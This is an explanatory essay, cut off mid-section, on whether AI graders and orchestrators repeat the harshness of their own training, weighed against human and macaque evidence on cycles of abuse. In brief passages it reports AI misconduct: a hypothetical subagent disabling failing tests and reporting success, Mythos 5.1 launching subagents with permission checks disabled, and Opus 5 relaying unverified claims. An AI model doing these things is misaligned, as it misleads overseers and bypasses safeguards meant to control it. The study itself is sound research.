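# Do AI models supervise other models the way they were themselves trained and overseen?

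## What exactly is being asked?

AI models now supervise much of the work that other AI models do. They score answers, watch for forbidden actions and run teams of models on long projects. A model with any of these jobs is an overseer. An overseer that scores outputs is a grader, or "LLM (large language model) judge". One that splits up a task, hands the parts to other models and accepts or rejects what comes back is an orchestrator, and the models under it are its subagents. Every overseer was itself overseen during training, when people and other models scored its work and tried to trick it into misbehaving. The question is whether that experience affects how the model later supervises others, and in particular whether harsh oversight makes it a harsher overseer.

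Suppose an orchestrator is moving a company's billing software to a new programming language and tells a subagent to repair the automated tests. The subagent reports that every test passes, but the orchestrator finds that the subagent switched off the twelve that failed. The orchestrator could explain the fault and send the work back, repeat the request, warn the subagent that one more failure will end its run, cut its budget, or replace it with a new subagent. Each option takes a few lines of text, and the billing task doesn't determine which one the orchestrator picks.

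The orchestrator has a lot of power over its subagents. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that creates subagents on demand. Its orchestrator can act directly, delegate or finish, and it sets each subagent's instructions, context, tools and underlying model. An orchestrator can also have many subagents. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model could coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, in the company's tests.

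The suspicion that harsh treatment repeats itself comes from research on families, where the cycle-of-violence hypothesis holds that children who suffer violence are more likely to become violent themselves, including toward their own children. The average effect in people looks modest, and researchers misjudged it for decades because of how they chose their cases and whom they watched most closely. When the hypothesis is applied to AI, the child corresponds to a model in training and the parent to the overseer that model becomes. The comparison suggests a pattern to look for and past research mistakes to avoid, without requiring that a model feel or resent anything.

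### How a model is made, and where overseers come in

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text, including the lines of a bullying boss or a patient teacher. The model has therefore learned from many descriptions of supervisors before anyone supervises it.

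In fine-tuning, the next stage, people or other models supply examples of good responses, and training makes each successive token of those examples more probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this later training, describes fine-tuning as imitation, which can teach whatever someone can demonstrate but not what someone can only judge. Reinforcement learning uses judgements. The model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a program that checks a sum, a person who prefers one answer to another, or a grader.

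Both methods change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes this point against the popular idea that training only adds a thin layer of manners and leaves the core of the model unchanged. If that idea were right, it would be hard to see how scoring a model's programming, for example, could affect how it later supervises other models. Shared parameters make such an effect possible, but experiments are needed to show whether it occurs.

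Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of how much oversight one model receives. Anthropic pays workers to choose between responses and to attack its models with adversarial prompts. Other models generated part of Opus 5's training data. Automated screening covered 15% of its reinforcement-learning transcripts, and the company used summaries to inspect more than a million training transcripts. Scores and examples change a model's parameters, whereas monitoring transcripts changes the model only if the developer acts on the findings.

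Graders do change other models. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored another model's answers against checklists of about seven yes-or-no criteria, and those scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Grading for fifty training steps cost about $12. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains small graders to reproduce the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the aim of using their scores to train other models. If GPT-4o marks too severely, the small grader may learn to do the same, and the models trained on its scores would then also be marked too severely.

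The question matters in large part because a style of supervision that passed from overseer to trainee could spread well beyond the model that first had it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of inheritance in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They instilled a trait in three copies of a small model, trained a successor on each copy's output, and repeated the step for ten generations. The original copies expressed the trait in every completion, the first successors in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), the tenth generation stopped expressing the trait, but a probe of the models' internal activity still detected it. The study is only loosely relevant, because the trait had nothing to do with supervising and the successors learned it from earlier models'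 text rather than from grades. But it suggests that an inherited style could disappear from the transcripts while some of it remains inside the model.

After release, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, and overseers act on its behaviour instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a classifier in the company's coding tool that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The same document reports that in very rare cases Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with their permission checks disabled, which made it a lax overseer while it was itself being overseen. Harsh words at this stage stay in the model's context (the text it is currently working from) and disappear with it unless someone saves them to a memory file or uses the transcript for training.

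### The parts of an oversight style

"Harsh" is too vague to measure directly, but researchers can measure at least six parts of an overseer's style: how severely it grades, how often it checks, how often it accuses wrongly, how often it threatens, how heavy its sanctions are, and how much it explains. Comparing overseers on these measures is fair only if they all judge the same work under the same instructions, because an overseer with worse subagents will find more fault.

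Severity is the best studied of the six. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. On a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient graders differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Yet all twelve models' scores correlated with human scores to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation shows whether a grader puts the essays in roughly the right order, which it can do even if it marks every essay down. Severity also changed by as much as 133 points when one version of a model replaced another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also found that graders with similar accuracy can differ in strictness. Its graders were right on 92.7% to 98.3% of items, but on the close calls that the study labels near-agreement, some accepted none and one accepted all.

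Checking concerns whether the overseer opens the files and reruns the tests before it decides, or takes the subagent's report on trust. The useful measure is the share of a subagent's claims that the overseer verifies. Too little checking is a real fault in current models. When Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of the Opus 5 assessment, the reviewer noted that the draft left out Opus 5's conduct as an orchestrator, and that early measurements suggested Opus 5 could pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to cover such settings in future.

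To count false accusations, a researcher has to give the overseer work known to be sound and record how often the overseer condemns it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), false accusations led agents to damage their own correct work in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to confess and then change work that didn't need fixing. Stronger models often made such changes even after recovering the evidence that supported their work.

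Threats and sanctions are easiest to separate in a game. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) put models in groups of five, where each could keep its tokens or add them to a common pool. A manager saw every contribution and had ten tokens to spend on punishment, each of which took three from its target, so the size of a sanction can be measured from 0 to 30. Threats appeared in the private messages, where only Claude Sonnet 4.5 warned others of punishment. Whether such a warning is a threat or a fair statement of the rules is debatable, so a researcher would need to define "threat" before counting them.

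Explanation is the share of rejections in which the supervisor identifies the fault and says how to fix it. A supervisor can do this at any level of severity, just as a strict teacher can be patient.

Combining the parts into one score would hide which part explains a model's behavior. For example, *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models behave at work, gave models 210 office tasks under a simulated human supervisor who was supportive, neutral or adverse. The adverse supervisor pressed for immediate progress, but also asked the model to skip verification, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. If a model then leaks a file, it may be reacting to the pressure or just following instructions.

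### Four hypotheses

Transmission means that the oversight a model received causally affects the oversight it gives. The exposure is the feature of training under study, such as threats or severe grades.

Like-for-like transmission means that models repeat the particular treatment they received, so a model that was threatened threatens the models it oversees. General harshness means that any kind of harsh oversight makes a model harsher in all respects. Reversal means that models with harsh overseers become lenient overseers themselves. The last hypothesis is that there is no transmission, and a model's conduct as an overseer depends on its role and instructions.

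The predictions differ once we compare the effects of two exposures, each measured against a copy of the same base model that had mild oversight.

| Hypothesis | After threats in training, with ordinary grades | After severe grades in training, with no threats |
|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like transmission | More threats, ordinary grading | More severe grading, no extra threats |
| General harshness | More threats, more severe grading, heavier sanctions | The same broad rise |
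| Reversal | Fewer threats, perhaps milder conduct overall | More lenient grading, perhaps milder conduct overall |
| No transmission | No difference from the mild copy | No difference from the mild copy |

An experiment that exposed models to threats and then counted only the threats they made would not show whether the models were copying that specific behavior or becoming harsher in general, since both would increase threats. Different parts of a supervision style could also carry over differently. For example, a model that was supervised severely and threatened might be severe with other models but threaten them less.

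Even under "no transmission", a model may oversee harshly because someone put it in charge, which is a role effect, or because its instructions call for it. Instructions clearly matter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, moving from the basic prompt to a long, detailed one cut the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3% to 52.4%. Orchestrators work under written rules too. Under one rule reproduced in *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, the orchestrator should prefer resuming a subagent that already has the relevant context. That rule would settle part of the billing example whatever the orchestrator's temperament.

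The evidence on roles is more mixed. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes research in which models playing subordinates were easier to persuade than models playing bosses, and more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers varied rank but not training history. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when groups of agents built a video game, naming one agent chief executive made little difference to the result.

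Differences between models persist even when role and instructions stay the same. In the study of judge design, swapping one grader for another changed leniency by 23.2 percentage points on average. That gap may not come from how the models were overseen, because commercial models also differ in size, data and much else. A model's behaviour as a subordinate is also a poor guide to how it will manage. In the game that Seyedin and colleagues ran, Grok 3 contributed nothing in 84% of its turns when there was no manager, yet groups it managed did almost as well as groups managed by Claude.

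### The causal question

We could settle the question by comparing how the same base model supervises other models after training runs that differ only in the oversight it received. Ordinary use of models never provides this comparison.

Let *Y* be one measured part of oversight style, say the number of threats per hundred rejections. Write *Y*(harsh) for its value after harsh oversight in training and *Y*(mild) for its value after mild oversight. The effect of interest is

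Δ = average of *Y*(harsh) − average of *Y*(mild),

where the averages run over several training runs. A training run is one complete training from a given starting point with a given random seed, and chance alone makes runs come out differently. Each part of the style has its own Δ. Like-for-like transmission predicts a positive Δ only for the part that matches the exposure, general harshness predicts one for all the harsh parts, reversal predicts negative values, and no transmission predicts values near zero.

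The word "only" in the question means that the two versions need the same tasks and the same amount of training. Even then, a severe grader might produce a more skilled model, which may reject more work because it spots more errors. Its higher rejection rate would look like inherited severity. Planting work of known quality helps tell the two apart, since a more skilled model should reject more bad work and less good work, while a model that is merely more severe rejects more of both.

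Nobody can raise the same child twice, so research on families has had to approximate this comparison. With language models, researchers can make it directly by training one base model in two ways. *Olmo 3* (2025) lets outside researchers do this, because it released a family of models with every training stage, checkpoint and data point. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a base model under harsh oversight and another under mild oversight, then had both supervise other models.

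## How strong is transmission in families, monkeys and workplaces?

Without that experiment, the closest evidence comes from people and animals. Researchers have studied parents who were maltreated as children, rhesus monkeys whose mothers abused them, and workplace supervisors who had abusive managers. In each setting, those who were treated harshly were more likely to treat others harshly once they had power over them. It is harder to establish how much more likely they were, and how far the treatment itself was the cause.

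### From a clinical impression to a cohort study

The idea that child maltreatment is passed between generations grew out of medical practice. In 1962 Kempe and colleagues described the battered child syndrome, and doctors and researchers began to treat child maltreatment as a serious public health problem. A year later Curtis discussed whether violence breeds violence. *Testing the cycle of maltreatment hypothesis* (Madigan, Cyr and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 1980 Garbarino and Gilliam called transmission between generations the field's "premier developmental hypothesis", but added that it had not yet passed scientific muster.

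Estimates of how often maltreated parents maltreat their own children have varied widely. In a study by Sroufe and colleagues, 70% of maltreated parents abused or neglected their children, but in work by Kaufman and Zigler, most did not (both cited in van IJzendoorn, Bakermans‐Kranenburg and colleagues, 2019, *Annual Research Review*).

In 1989 the psychologist Cathy Spatz Widom published a critical review of this literature and a cohort study, both on the "cycle of violence". Many earlier researchers had asked adults to remember their childhoods. For the cohort study, Widom instead started with children whose abuse or neglect officials had documented between 1967 and 1971, matched them with children who had no such record, and compared the two groups' later arrests. The abused and neglected children were arrested more often for violent crime, but most had no arrests for violent crime.

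Widom's 1989 result concerns arrests for violence, not harsh parenting. A model that behaved worse in general after harsh oversight would resemble that result, but transmission, as used here, requires the model to treat its own subordinates more harshly. In 2015, Widom and colleagues studied the cohort's own children and found that the strength of the link depended on the type of maltreatment and on whose reports they used.

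Madigan and colleagues distinguish parents who were abused and then abuse their own child from parents who were abused and whose child is then abused by someone else, such as a relative or neighbour. Few studies separate the two, so the pooled figures include some families in which the parent harmed nobody. Only a parent who commits abuse corresponds to an overseer that becomes harsh.

### What the pooled studies found

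A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. The usual unit in this field is Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within the groups:

*d* = (average of exposed group − average of unexposed group) / standard deviation.

If *d* were 1, parents who were maltreated as children would score, on average, one standard deviation higher on maltreating their own children than parents who were not. Many of the original studies classified families as "maltreating" or "not maltreating" instead of scoring them, and meta-analysts convert those counts into *d* too.

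Madigan and colleagues gathered 142 studies covering 227,918 pairs of parents and children. For maltreatment in general, the effect size across 80 studies was *d* = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.54). They also examined whether each type of maltreatment recurs in the next generation.

| Type of maltreatment in both generations | Studies | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
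| Emotional abuse | 18 | 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.71 |
| Physical abuse | 61 | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Sexual abuse | 18 | 0.39 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Neglect | 13 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.37 |

Emotional abuse, which includes threats and belittling, is the type most like what a model could receive through text. It also has the highest estimate, although its interval overlaps those for physical and sexual abuse.

The table alone doesn't show whether each type of maltreatment also leads to the others, so it can't be used to distinguish like-for-like transmission from general harshness. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues interpret these results as showing that emotional and sexual abuse tended to recur as the same type, while physical abuse and neglect led more broadly to various kinds of maltreatment. The human evidence therefore doesn't favour one hypothesis for every type of maltreatment.

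Study quality affected the results less than critics had expected. Madigan and colleagues scored the studies on 13 points, such as whether researchers had recorded maltreatment as it happened and whether they had controlled for other differences between families. More rigorous studies found weaker transmission of physical abuse, but rigour made no significant difference for the other types of maltreatment.

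Assink and colleagues reached a higher figure in a separate meta-analysis of 84 studies, about half of which Madigan and colleagues had also used. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, who rated it the best evidence available, report its overall *d* as 0.60. They also report that Assink and colleagues checked for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null results. The check used trim-and-fill, a method that looks for a lopsided scatter of results and adds hypothetical missing studies to balance it. This added 18 studies and raised *d* to 0.70. Corrections for publication bias more often shrink an effect, as in one meta-analysis of parenting programmes where trim-and-fill cut the apparent benefit from 0.13 to 0.02.

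So there is little sign that missing null results created the link. But a scatter of results can be lopsided for reasons other than unpublished studies, and the correction doesn't account for badly designed studies. In Assink and colleagues' data, lower-quality studies tended to report larger effects. The 21 high-quality studies gave a *d* of 0.49, which is a better guide than 0.70. The estimate was also higher when officials had documented the child's maltreatment (0.76) than when researchers identified it in other ways (0.47). Official records may reflect which families the authorities were watching as well as what parents did.

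Van IJzendoorn and colleagues then combined the meta-analyses in an umbrella review. They obtained a *d* of 0.47 for a parent's own history of maltreatment, the largest of the antecedents they examined, ahead of parental personality (0.45), violence between partners (0.41), low socioeconomic status (0.34) and a raised resting heart rate (0.24). The 0.47 figure draws on the same two overlapping meta-analyses, plus a small one on sexual offenders, so it isn't independent confirmation.

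Pooled estimates can also be much higher than the largest single study's estimate. For partner violence, the largest study in the umbrella review, with 2,508 mothers, found effects of 0.20 on emotional abuse and 0.10 on physical abuse, compared with pooled values of 0.47 and 0.35. The review has no such comparison for a parent's own history of being maltreated, because neither large meta-analysis reported its largest study separately. An association somewhat below 0.47 would not be very surprising.

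### Is 0.47 a weak effect?

Three conversions make the number easier to picture. They assume that the tendency to maltreat has a roughly bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both groups. Where group size affects the result, they also assume that the groups are the same size.

The probability that a randomly chosen exposed person scores higher than a randomly chosen unexposed person is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For *d* = 0.47, this is about 63%, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The correlation between exposure and outcome is *d*/√(*d*² + 4), or about 0.23. Its square is the share of variance explained, about 5%. The other 95% comes from everything else that makes parents differ and from measurement error.

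The last step converts *d* to an odds ratio, e^(π*d*/√3), which is about 2.35. Suppose 10% of parents without a history of maltreatment maltreat their children. Their odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 2.35 gives odds of 0.261 for parents with such a history, or a probability of about 21%. With a base rate of 5%, the same odds ratio gives about 11%.

Transmission in families can fairly be called weak if the aim is to predict what one person will do. At a base rate of 10%, nearly four out of five parents with a history of abuse don't maltreat their children. Madigan and colleagues call their own estimate of 0.47 modest. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so their estimate is just short of medium.

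The word is misleading for a whole population. Among 1,000 parents, 250 of whom were maltreated as children, the rates of 21% and 10% above imply that about 52 of the 250 would maltreat their own children, as would 75 of the other 750. If the 250 had the lower rate, the total would fall from about 127 to 100. That is a reduction of about a fifth, even though childhood maltreatment explains only 5% of the variance. The reduction would be this large only if the link were wholly causal. If poverty raises the risk in both generations, part of the excess would remain even if the 250 had not been maltreated.

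The same example shows why most parents who maltreat their children can have no history of being maltreated themselves, even when such a history doubles the risk. Alink, Ereyi-Osas and colleagues object that tests of the hypothesis have usually looked only at whether maltreatment is present or absent across generations, which misses the variety of paths families take. McKenzie and colleagues' 2021 study of Australian child-protection records covered 32,574 parent-child pairs. Maltreatment appeared in both generations in 2.2% of pairs, only in the parent's childhood in 6.9%, only in the child's in 2.8%, and in neither in 88%.

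Those figures imply that 24% of parents with a record had a child with a record, compared with 3% of other parents. The odds ratio is about 10, several times the ratio equivalent to a *d* of 0.47. But more than half of the children with a record had parents without one. The Australian ratio is also a poor measure of causation, because when a system keeps files on both generations, its staff may be more likely to notice the children of families they already know.

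The human *d* doesn't carry over directly to models, because it divides the difference between groups by the spread among people. Parents differ in income, health and temperament, while copies of one base model that differ only in random seed may be far more alike. Suppose harsh oversight in training raised an overseer's threats from four per hundred rejections to five. *d* would be 1 if the standard deviation across training runs were one threat per hundred rejections, and 0.1 if it were ten, but subagents would receive the same number of extra threats in both cases. The raw difference Δ is therefore more useful for models, especially when one overseer may handle an enormous number of subagents.

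### Monkeys raised by other mothers

Parents give their children both genes and an upbringing, and the effects of the two are hard to separate in family surveys. Cross-fostering separates them by swapping newborns between mothers. Dario Maestripieri, who studies primate behaviour at the University of Chicago, published a cross-fostering study of rhesus macaques in 2005.

Abuse is easier to identify in macaques than in people because observers can watch from a tower and record what happens, rather than rely on memory or official files. *Maternal Care Patterns and Behavioral Development of Rhesus Macaque Abused Infants* (McCormack, Sanchez and colleagues, 2006) lists the behaviour that counts as abuse, including dragging an infant by its tail or leg, crushing it against the ground and throwing it. In large captive groups, mothers physically abuse 5% to 10% of the infants born each year, and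 most mothers never abuse an infant.

*Mechanisms underlying the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in nonhuman primates*, a set of lecture slides by Maestripieri (2011), describes a study of 32 female monkeys. Eight grew up with their own abusive mothers, and eight with their own non-abusive mothers. The other 16 were swapped within 24 to 48 hours of birth: nine born to non-abusive mothers grew up with abusive ones, and seven born to abusive mothers grew up with non-abusive ones. Maestripieri followed the females for four to five years, until they had their first infants.

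Of 16 female monkeys abused in infancy, nine abused their firstborn. (The slides list 17 females with abusive rearing mothers, one more than the published count.) None of the 15 raised by non-abusive mothers did. If upbringing made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, so the result is strong evidence that experience matters, even though the sample is tiny.

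The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Nine of 16 is 56%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 80%. Only 5% to 10% of infants in these populations suffer abuse, so a group of 15 ordinary mothers could easily include no abusers. The true gap might be much smaller than 56 percentage points.

The evidence against a genetic contribution is even weaker. It comes mainly from the seven females that were born to abusive mothers but raised by non-abusive foster mothers. None of the seven became abusive. If a third of such females would abuse their young however they were raised, a group of seven would still contain no abusers about 6% of the time. The experiment makes a purely genetic explanation very unlikely, but genes could still play some part.

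Maestripieri later reported signs that genes might play a part. Abusive mothers were more likely to carry a short version of a gene involved in recycling serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Abuse also ran along maternal lines in records of more than 3,000 monkeys, but either shared genes or shared upbringing would produce that pattern. Abusive mothers treated unrelated adopted infants much as they treated their own. This doesn't clearly support either explanation, but it shows that the abuse was a settled behaviour rather than a reaction to something peculiar in their own young.

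Cross-fostering also leaves open which part of the upbringing caused the harm. When McCormack and colleagues compared ten abusive mothers with ten others, the abusive mothers pushed their infants away about four times as often and broke off contact more in the early months. An infant fostered by an abusive mother experienced the abuse and this rejection together. Maestripieri's later work suggested that the two have different effects. Abuse was associated with stronger stress-hormone responses, and frequent rejection with lower levels of a serotonin by-product in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. Among abused females, those that became abusive had lower levels of this by-product than those that did not.

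The same problem would arise if a model received harsh grades, threats and frequent inspections together. Any change in how it supervised other models could come from one of these or from their combination.

Later cross-fostering research has improved on the design but has not repeated the central test. *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function*, a 2025 study of the body's stress-hormone system, describes randomly assigning infants to maltreating or competent foster mothers on the first day of life. Random assignment guards against researchers placing sturdier infants with rougher mothers, and the earlier swap leaves less time with the biological mother. But the study measured stress hormones in juvenile and adolescent animals, which can show that early care has a lasting physical effect but not that this effect makes a mother abusive.

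Researchers don't yet know how the behaviour passes from mother to daughter. McCormack and colleagues name social learning and changes in physiology as the candidates. If daughters learn it by copying, the monkeys are more relevant to AI, because models can also learn by imitating examples. If stress hormones are responsible, we can infer little from the monkeys about what training would do, since models have no such hormones.

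### Managers who pass abuse down

Workplace supervisors are more like orchestrators than parents are, because they also assign tasks, judge the work and answer to someone above them. Organisational researchers call it a trickle-down effect when attitudes or behaviour spread from one level of a hierarchy to the next. They define abusive supervision as sustained hostile words and gestures, as perceived by subordinates, excluding physical contact. A typical example is putting someone down in front of colleagues.

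*A Trickle-Down Model of Abusive Supervision* (Mawritz, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea across three levels in 288 work groups from industries such as retail, insurance and health care. Supervisors rated how abusively their own managers behaved, and at least three employees in each group rated the supervisor. Everyone answered the same 15 questions on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always).

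The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.36, so they shared about 13% of their variance, compared with 5% for the family estimate. The comparison makes the workplace result look stronger than it should, because it sets one survey against a pooled figure, and the two fields measure very different behaviour. Abuse was also uncommon. Managers averaged 1.76 on the seven-point scale and supervisors 1.88, so much of the correlation reflects differences between people who were seldom abusive and people who almost never were.

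Different people rated the manager and the supervisor, which is the study's best feature. If supervisors had rated both their boss and themselves, a gloomy mood or a low threshold for calling something abusive could have linked the two ratings. Mawritz and colleagues lacked this protection when they compared managers' abuse with employees' misconduct, because supervisors rated both. When the researchers accounted for the supervisor's own behaviour, the regression coefficient linking those two ratings fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. Having the same person give both ratings could explain part of the remaining link, and so could a generally hostile workplace.

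The recruitment and the timing are the weaker features. University students each found a working adult, who passed questionnaires to four colleagues and the supervisor. This reaches many organisations quickly, but the people who agree to take part may not be typical, and a supervisor who abuses staff has some reason to decline. Each group also answered in a single period, so the results can't show whether the manager's behaviour came first.

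Several explanations fit a correlation of this kind. Mawritz and colleagues favour social learning, in which supervisors learn how a boss behaves from their own managers. *An analysis of the trickle-down effect of supervisor knowledge hiding*, which concerns bosses who withhold information, lists two other common explanations: social exchange and displaced aggression, in which someone who can't safely retaliate against the boss takes the anger out on someone else. If supervisors are copying their managers, they should repeat the particular behaviour they saw. Displaced anger could take almost any form, so it would suggest a more general harshness.

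There may also be no transmission at all. Mawritz and colleagues explain why members of a group behave alike by citing a theory that people join groups that suit them and leave groups that don't. The same process could equally produce the correlation between levels. A firm that rewards bullying will promote bullies at both levels and lose the gentler candidates. Similarly, an AI company might train a model harshly and also write harsh instructions for it to follow as an orchestrator. The model's training and its supervision of other models would then both be harsh, even if the training had no effect on how it supervised.

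Some supervisors may be harsh partly because their staff behave badly. Simon and colleagues surveyed employees six times for a 2015 study and found that abusive supervision and employees' counterproductive behaviour each predicted the other over time.

Meta-analyses have estimated the associations more precisely without resolving these doubts. *Antecedents of Abusive Supervision*, by Zhang and Bednall (2016), pooled 74 studies with 30,063 participants. It grouped the possible causes into supervisor characteristics, organisational characteristics, subordinate characteristics and demographics, and the results generally matched expectations in all four categories. But QIC-WD's *Abusive Supervision*, a research summary from an American centre on the child-welfare workforce, cautions that meta-analyses in this field have dealt with factors "merely associated" with abuse. Pooling one-time surveys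 can't show which behaviour started first, or whether a third factor caused both.

Even if the trickle-down effect is causal, it may not last. The supervisors in Mawritz and colleagues' study still worked for the managers they described. They may have been passing on that week's pressure, or following what they took to be the firm's rules, and might have stopped once the manager left. A child who becomes a parent decades later, or a monkey whose mother stopped abusing her years before, must carry the effect in some lasting form. To find out whether workplace abuse also has a lasting effect, researchers would need to follow supervisors into new jobs under different managers and ask their new staff how they behave.

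## How did selection and detection bias distort the human findings, and could they do so with models?

For decades, many clinicians and some judges believed that people abused as children would almost certainly abuse their own children. The cases behind this belief were real, but researchers had often chosen them because of how they turned out, which is selection bias. Authorities may also have watched some families more closely than others and so found more of their misconduct, which is detection bias. A third problem is confounding, in which another factor, such as poverty, contributes to both the early abuse and the later behaviour. Anyone who compares existing AI overseers faces all three problems, because developers have already decided how to train those models, which to release and how closely to monitor them.

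### Working backwards from known offenders

In 1968 Steele and Pollock studied 60 parents who had abused their children and found that all 60 had been abused themselves. *Intergenerational transmission of maltreatment*, a review from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, explains that this doesn't show how often abuse is passed on, because a study that starts with abusive parents leaves out everyone who suffered abuse and then raised children without harming them. Clinicians also seldom see those people because, as Skeptic's *How Accurate is the "Cycle of Abuse"?* points out, they aren't in therapy or prison telling their stories.

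A 1979 study by Hunter and Kilstrom did include them. The researchers interviewed the families of 282 premature or ill babies about the parents' own childhoods. A year later they checked which families had official reports of maltreatment.

| Parent's childhood | Reported for maltreatment | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of maltreatment | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| No such history | 1 | 232 | 233 |
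| Total | 10 | 272 | 282 |

Of the ten families reported for maltreatment, nine (90%) had a parent with a history of it. Those nine were 18% of the 49 families with such a history. The 90% figure is the probability of a history given maltreatment. Predicting what a parent will do requires the probability of maltreatment given a history, which is 18%.

Confusing the two can do harm. The psychologist Edward Zigler took up the subject after a lawyer described a client who had lost custody of her children solely because she had been abused as a child. The 1987 Los Angeles Times report *Does Abused Child Become Bad Parent?* recounts this case and that of a woman who decided to stay childless after a counsellor told her the cycle would inevitably repeat itself.

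Only 0.4% of the families without a history were reported, so the risk was about 43 times as high in families with one, and the link is not weak despite the 18% figure. The ratio is very uncertain, because only one family in the comparison group was reported and a second would have halved it. The 18% is probably too low, since the follow-up lasted only a year and counted only official reports.

The backward figure also depends on how common a history of abuse is in the population studied. If *h* is the share of families with a history, *r*₁ their risk of maltreatment and *r*₀ the risk in other families, then the share of maltreating families that have a history is

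*h* *r*₁ / (*h* *r*₁ + (1 − *h*) *r*₀).

In Hunter and Kilstrom's sample, *h* was 17%. It was only about 3% in Dixon and colleagues' study of 4,351 English families, one of many covered by the 2012 review *Does Maltreatment Beget Maltreatment?* (Thornberry, Knight and Lovegrove). Within 13 months of a birth, child protection services had received referrals for 6.7% of the families with a history and 0.4% of the others. Families with a history had about 16 times the risk, but they made up only nine of the 27 referred families because there were so few of them.

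By 1987, published estimates of how many abused children became abusive parents ranged from 18% to at least 90%. Kaufman and Zigler reviewed more than 40 articles and put the figure at about 30%, give or take five points, which was about six times the estimated 5% rate among parents in the general population. Their estimate was much better than those near 90%, but it was based on only three prospective studies, two of which used small, high-risk samples.

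The findings also depend on how mistreatment is defined. Egeland, Jacobvitz and Sroufe followed poor mothers in the American Midwest and used a broad definition that included suspected cases. Under it, 70% of the mothers with a history of maltreatment mistreated their children, but so did 47% of the mothers without one. With a narrower definition the figures were 38% and 7%, though the 7% figure covers a shorter period. The broad definition gives higher rates but a weaker link, with a ratio of 1.5 instead of about 5.

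Researchers can safely work backwards from offenders to their histories if they also examine people who did not offend. In Hunter and Kilstrom's data, 90% of the reported families had a history of abuse, compared with 15% of the unreported ones (40 of 272). The odds ratio is (9 × 232) / (1 × 40), or about 52, whether one starts from the histories or from the reports. But the two groups have to come from the same population, and prisoners and patients usually don't represent everyone who offends. AIFS cites a study in which 93% of imprisoned Australian sex offenders said they had been sexually abused as children. Skeptic describes a later study that used official records for 38,282 Australian males, in which only 4% of adult sexual offenders had a confirmed history of such abuse. Part of the gap arises because the first study relied on offenders' own accounts and the second counted only confirmed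 cases, which miss a lot of abuse. The prison figure could not have shown that abused boys usually become offenders, and in the later study only 3% of them did.

A study of AI models could make this mistake by starting with notorious overseers. Suppose ten orchestrators become known for threatening their subagents, and a researcher finds that nine of them faced adversarial prompts during training. To tell whether that training is linked to the threats, the researcher would need to know how many other orchestrators had it too. It may be common, since large developers routinely attack their own models to find weaknesses. If 95% of all orchestrators in use had this kind of training, nine out of ten would be slightly fewer than expected.

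A researcher who already knows which models turned out badly can also pick an explanation from hundreds of features of their training. One model might have had severe graders, another frequent inspections, and a third testers who insulted it, and any of these can seem to explain the outcome afterwards. Sigmund Freud, quoted in Skeptic, observed that when we trace a development backwards from its final stage "the connection appears continuous", but that the sequence no longer looks inevitable when we start from the beginning.

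Choosing famous cases is also misleading, because a heavily used model has more chances to produce one. Suppose two orchestrators each threaten a subagent once in 100,000 tasks. The one that handles ten million tasks will make about 100 threats, while the one that handles 10,000 will probably make none. If the popular model also had the harsher training, a collection of news stories would suggest a link between harsh training and threats, even though both models make threats at the same rate.

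Selection can also hide a real effect. In a large study of children born around Avon in England, families that maltreated their children were less likely to return the questionnaires, so the researchers had the least data on the families they most needed to study. Developers create a similar gap when they decide which models to release. Suppose that 30 of 100 harshly trained models become harsh overseers, compared with 10 of 100 mildly trained ones, and that testing before release removes 80% of the harsh overseers from both groups. That would leave six harsh overseers among the 76 released models in the first group and two among the 92 in the second. The difference between the groups would shrink from 20 percentage points to less than six, and outside researchers, who can study only released models, might well miss it.

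### Who gets watched

Following people forward in time avoids the worst of these problems, but researchers still have to find out who maltreats their children. In 2015, Widom, Sally Czaja and Kimberly DuMont published evidence that official records, the obvious source, may exaggerate transmission.

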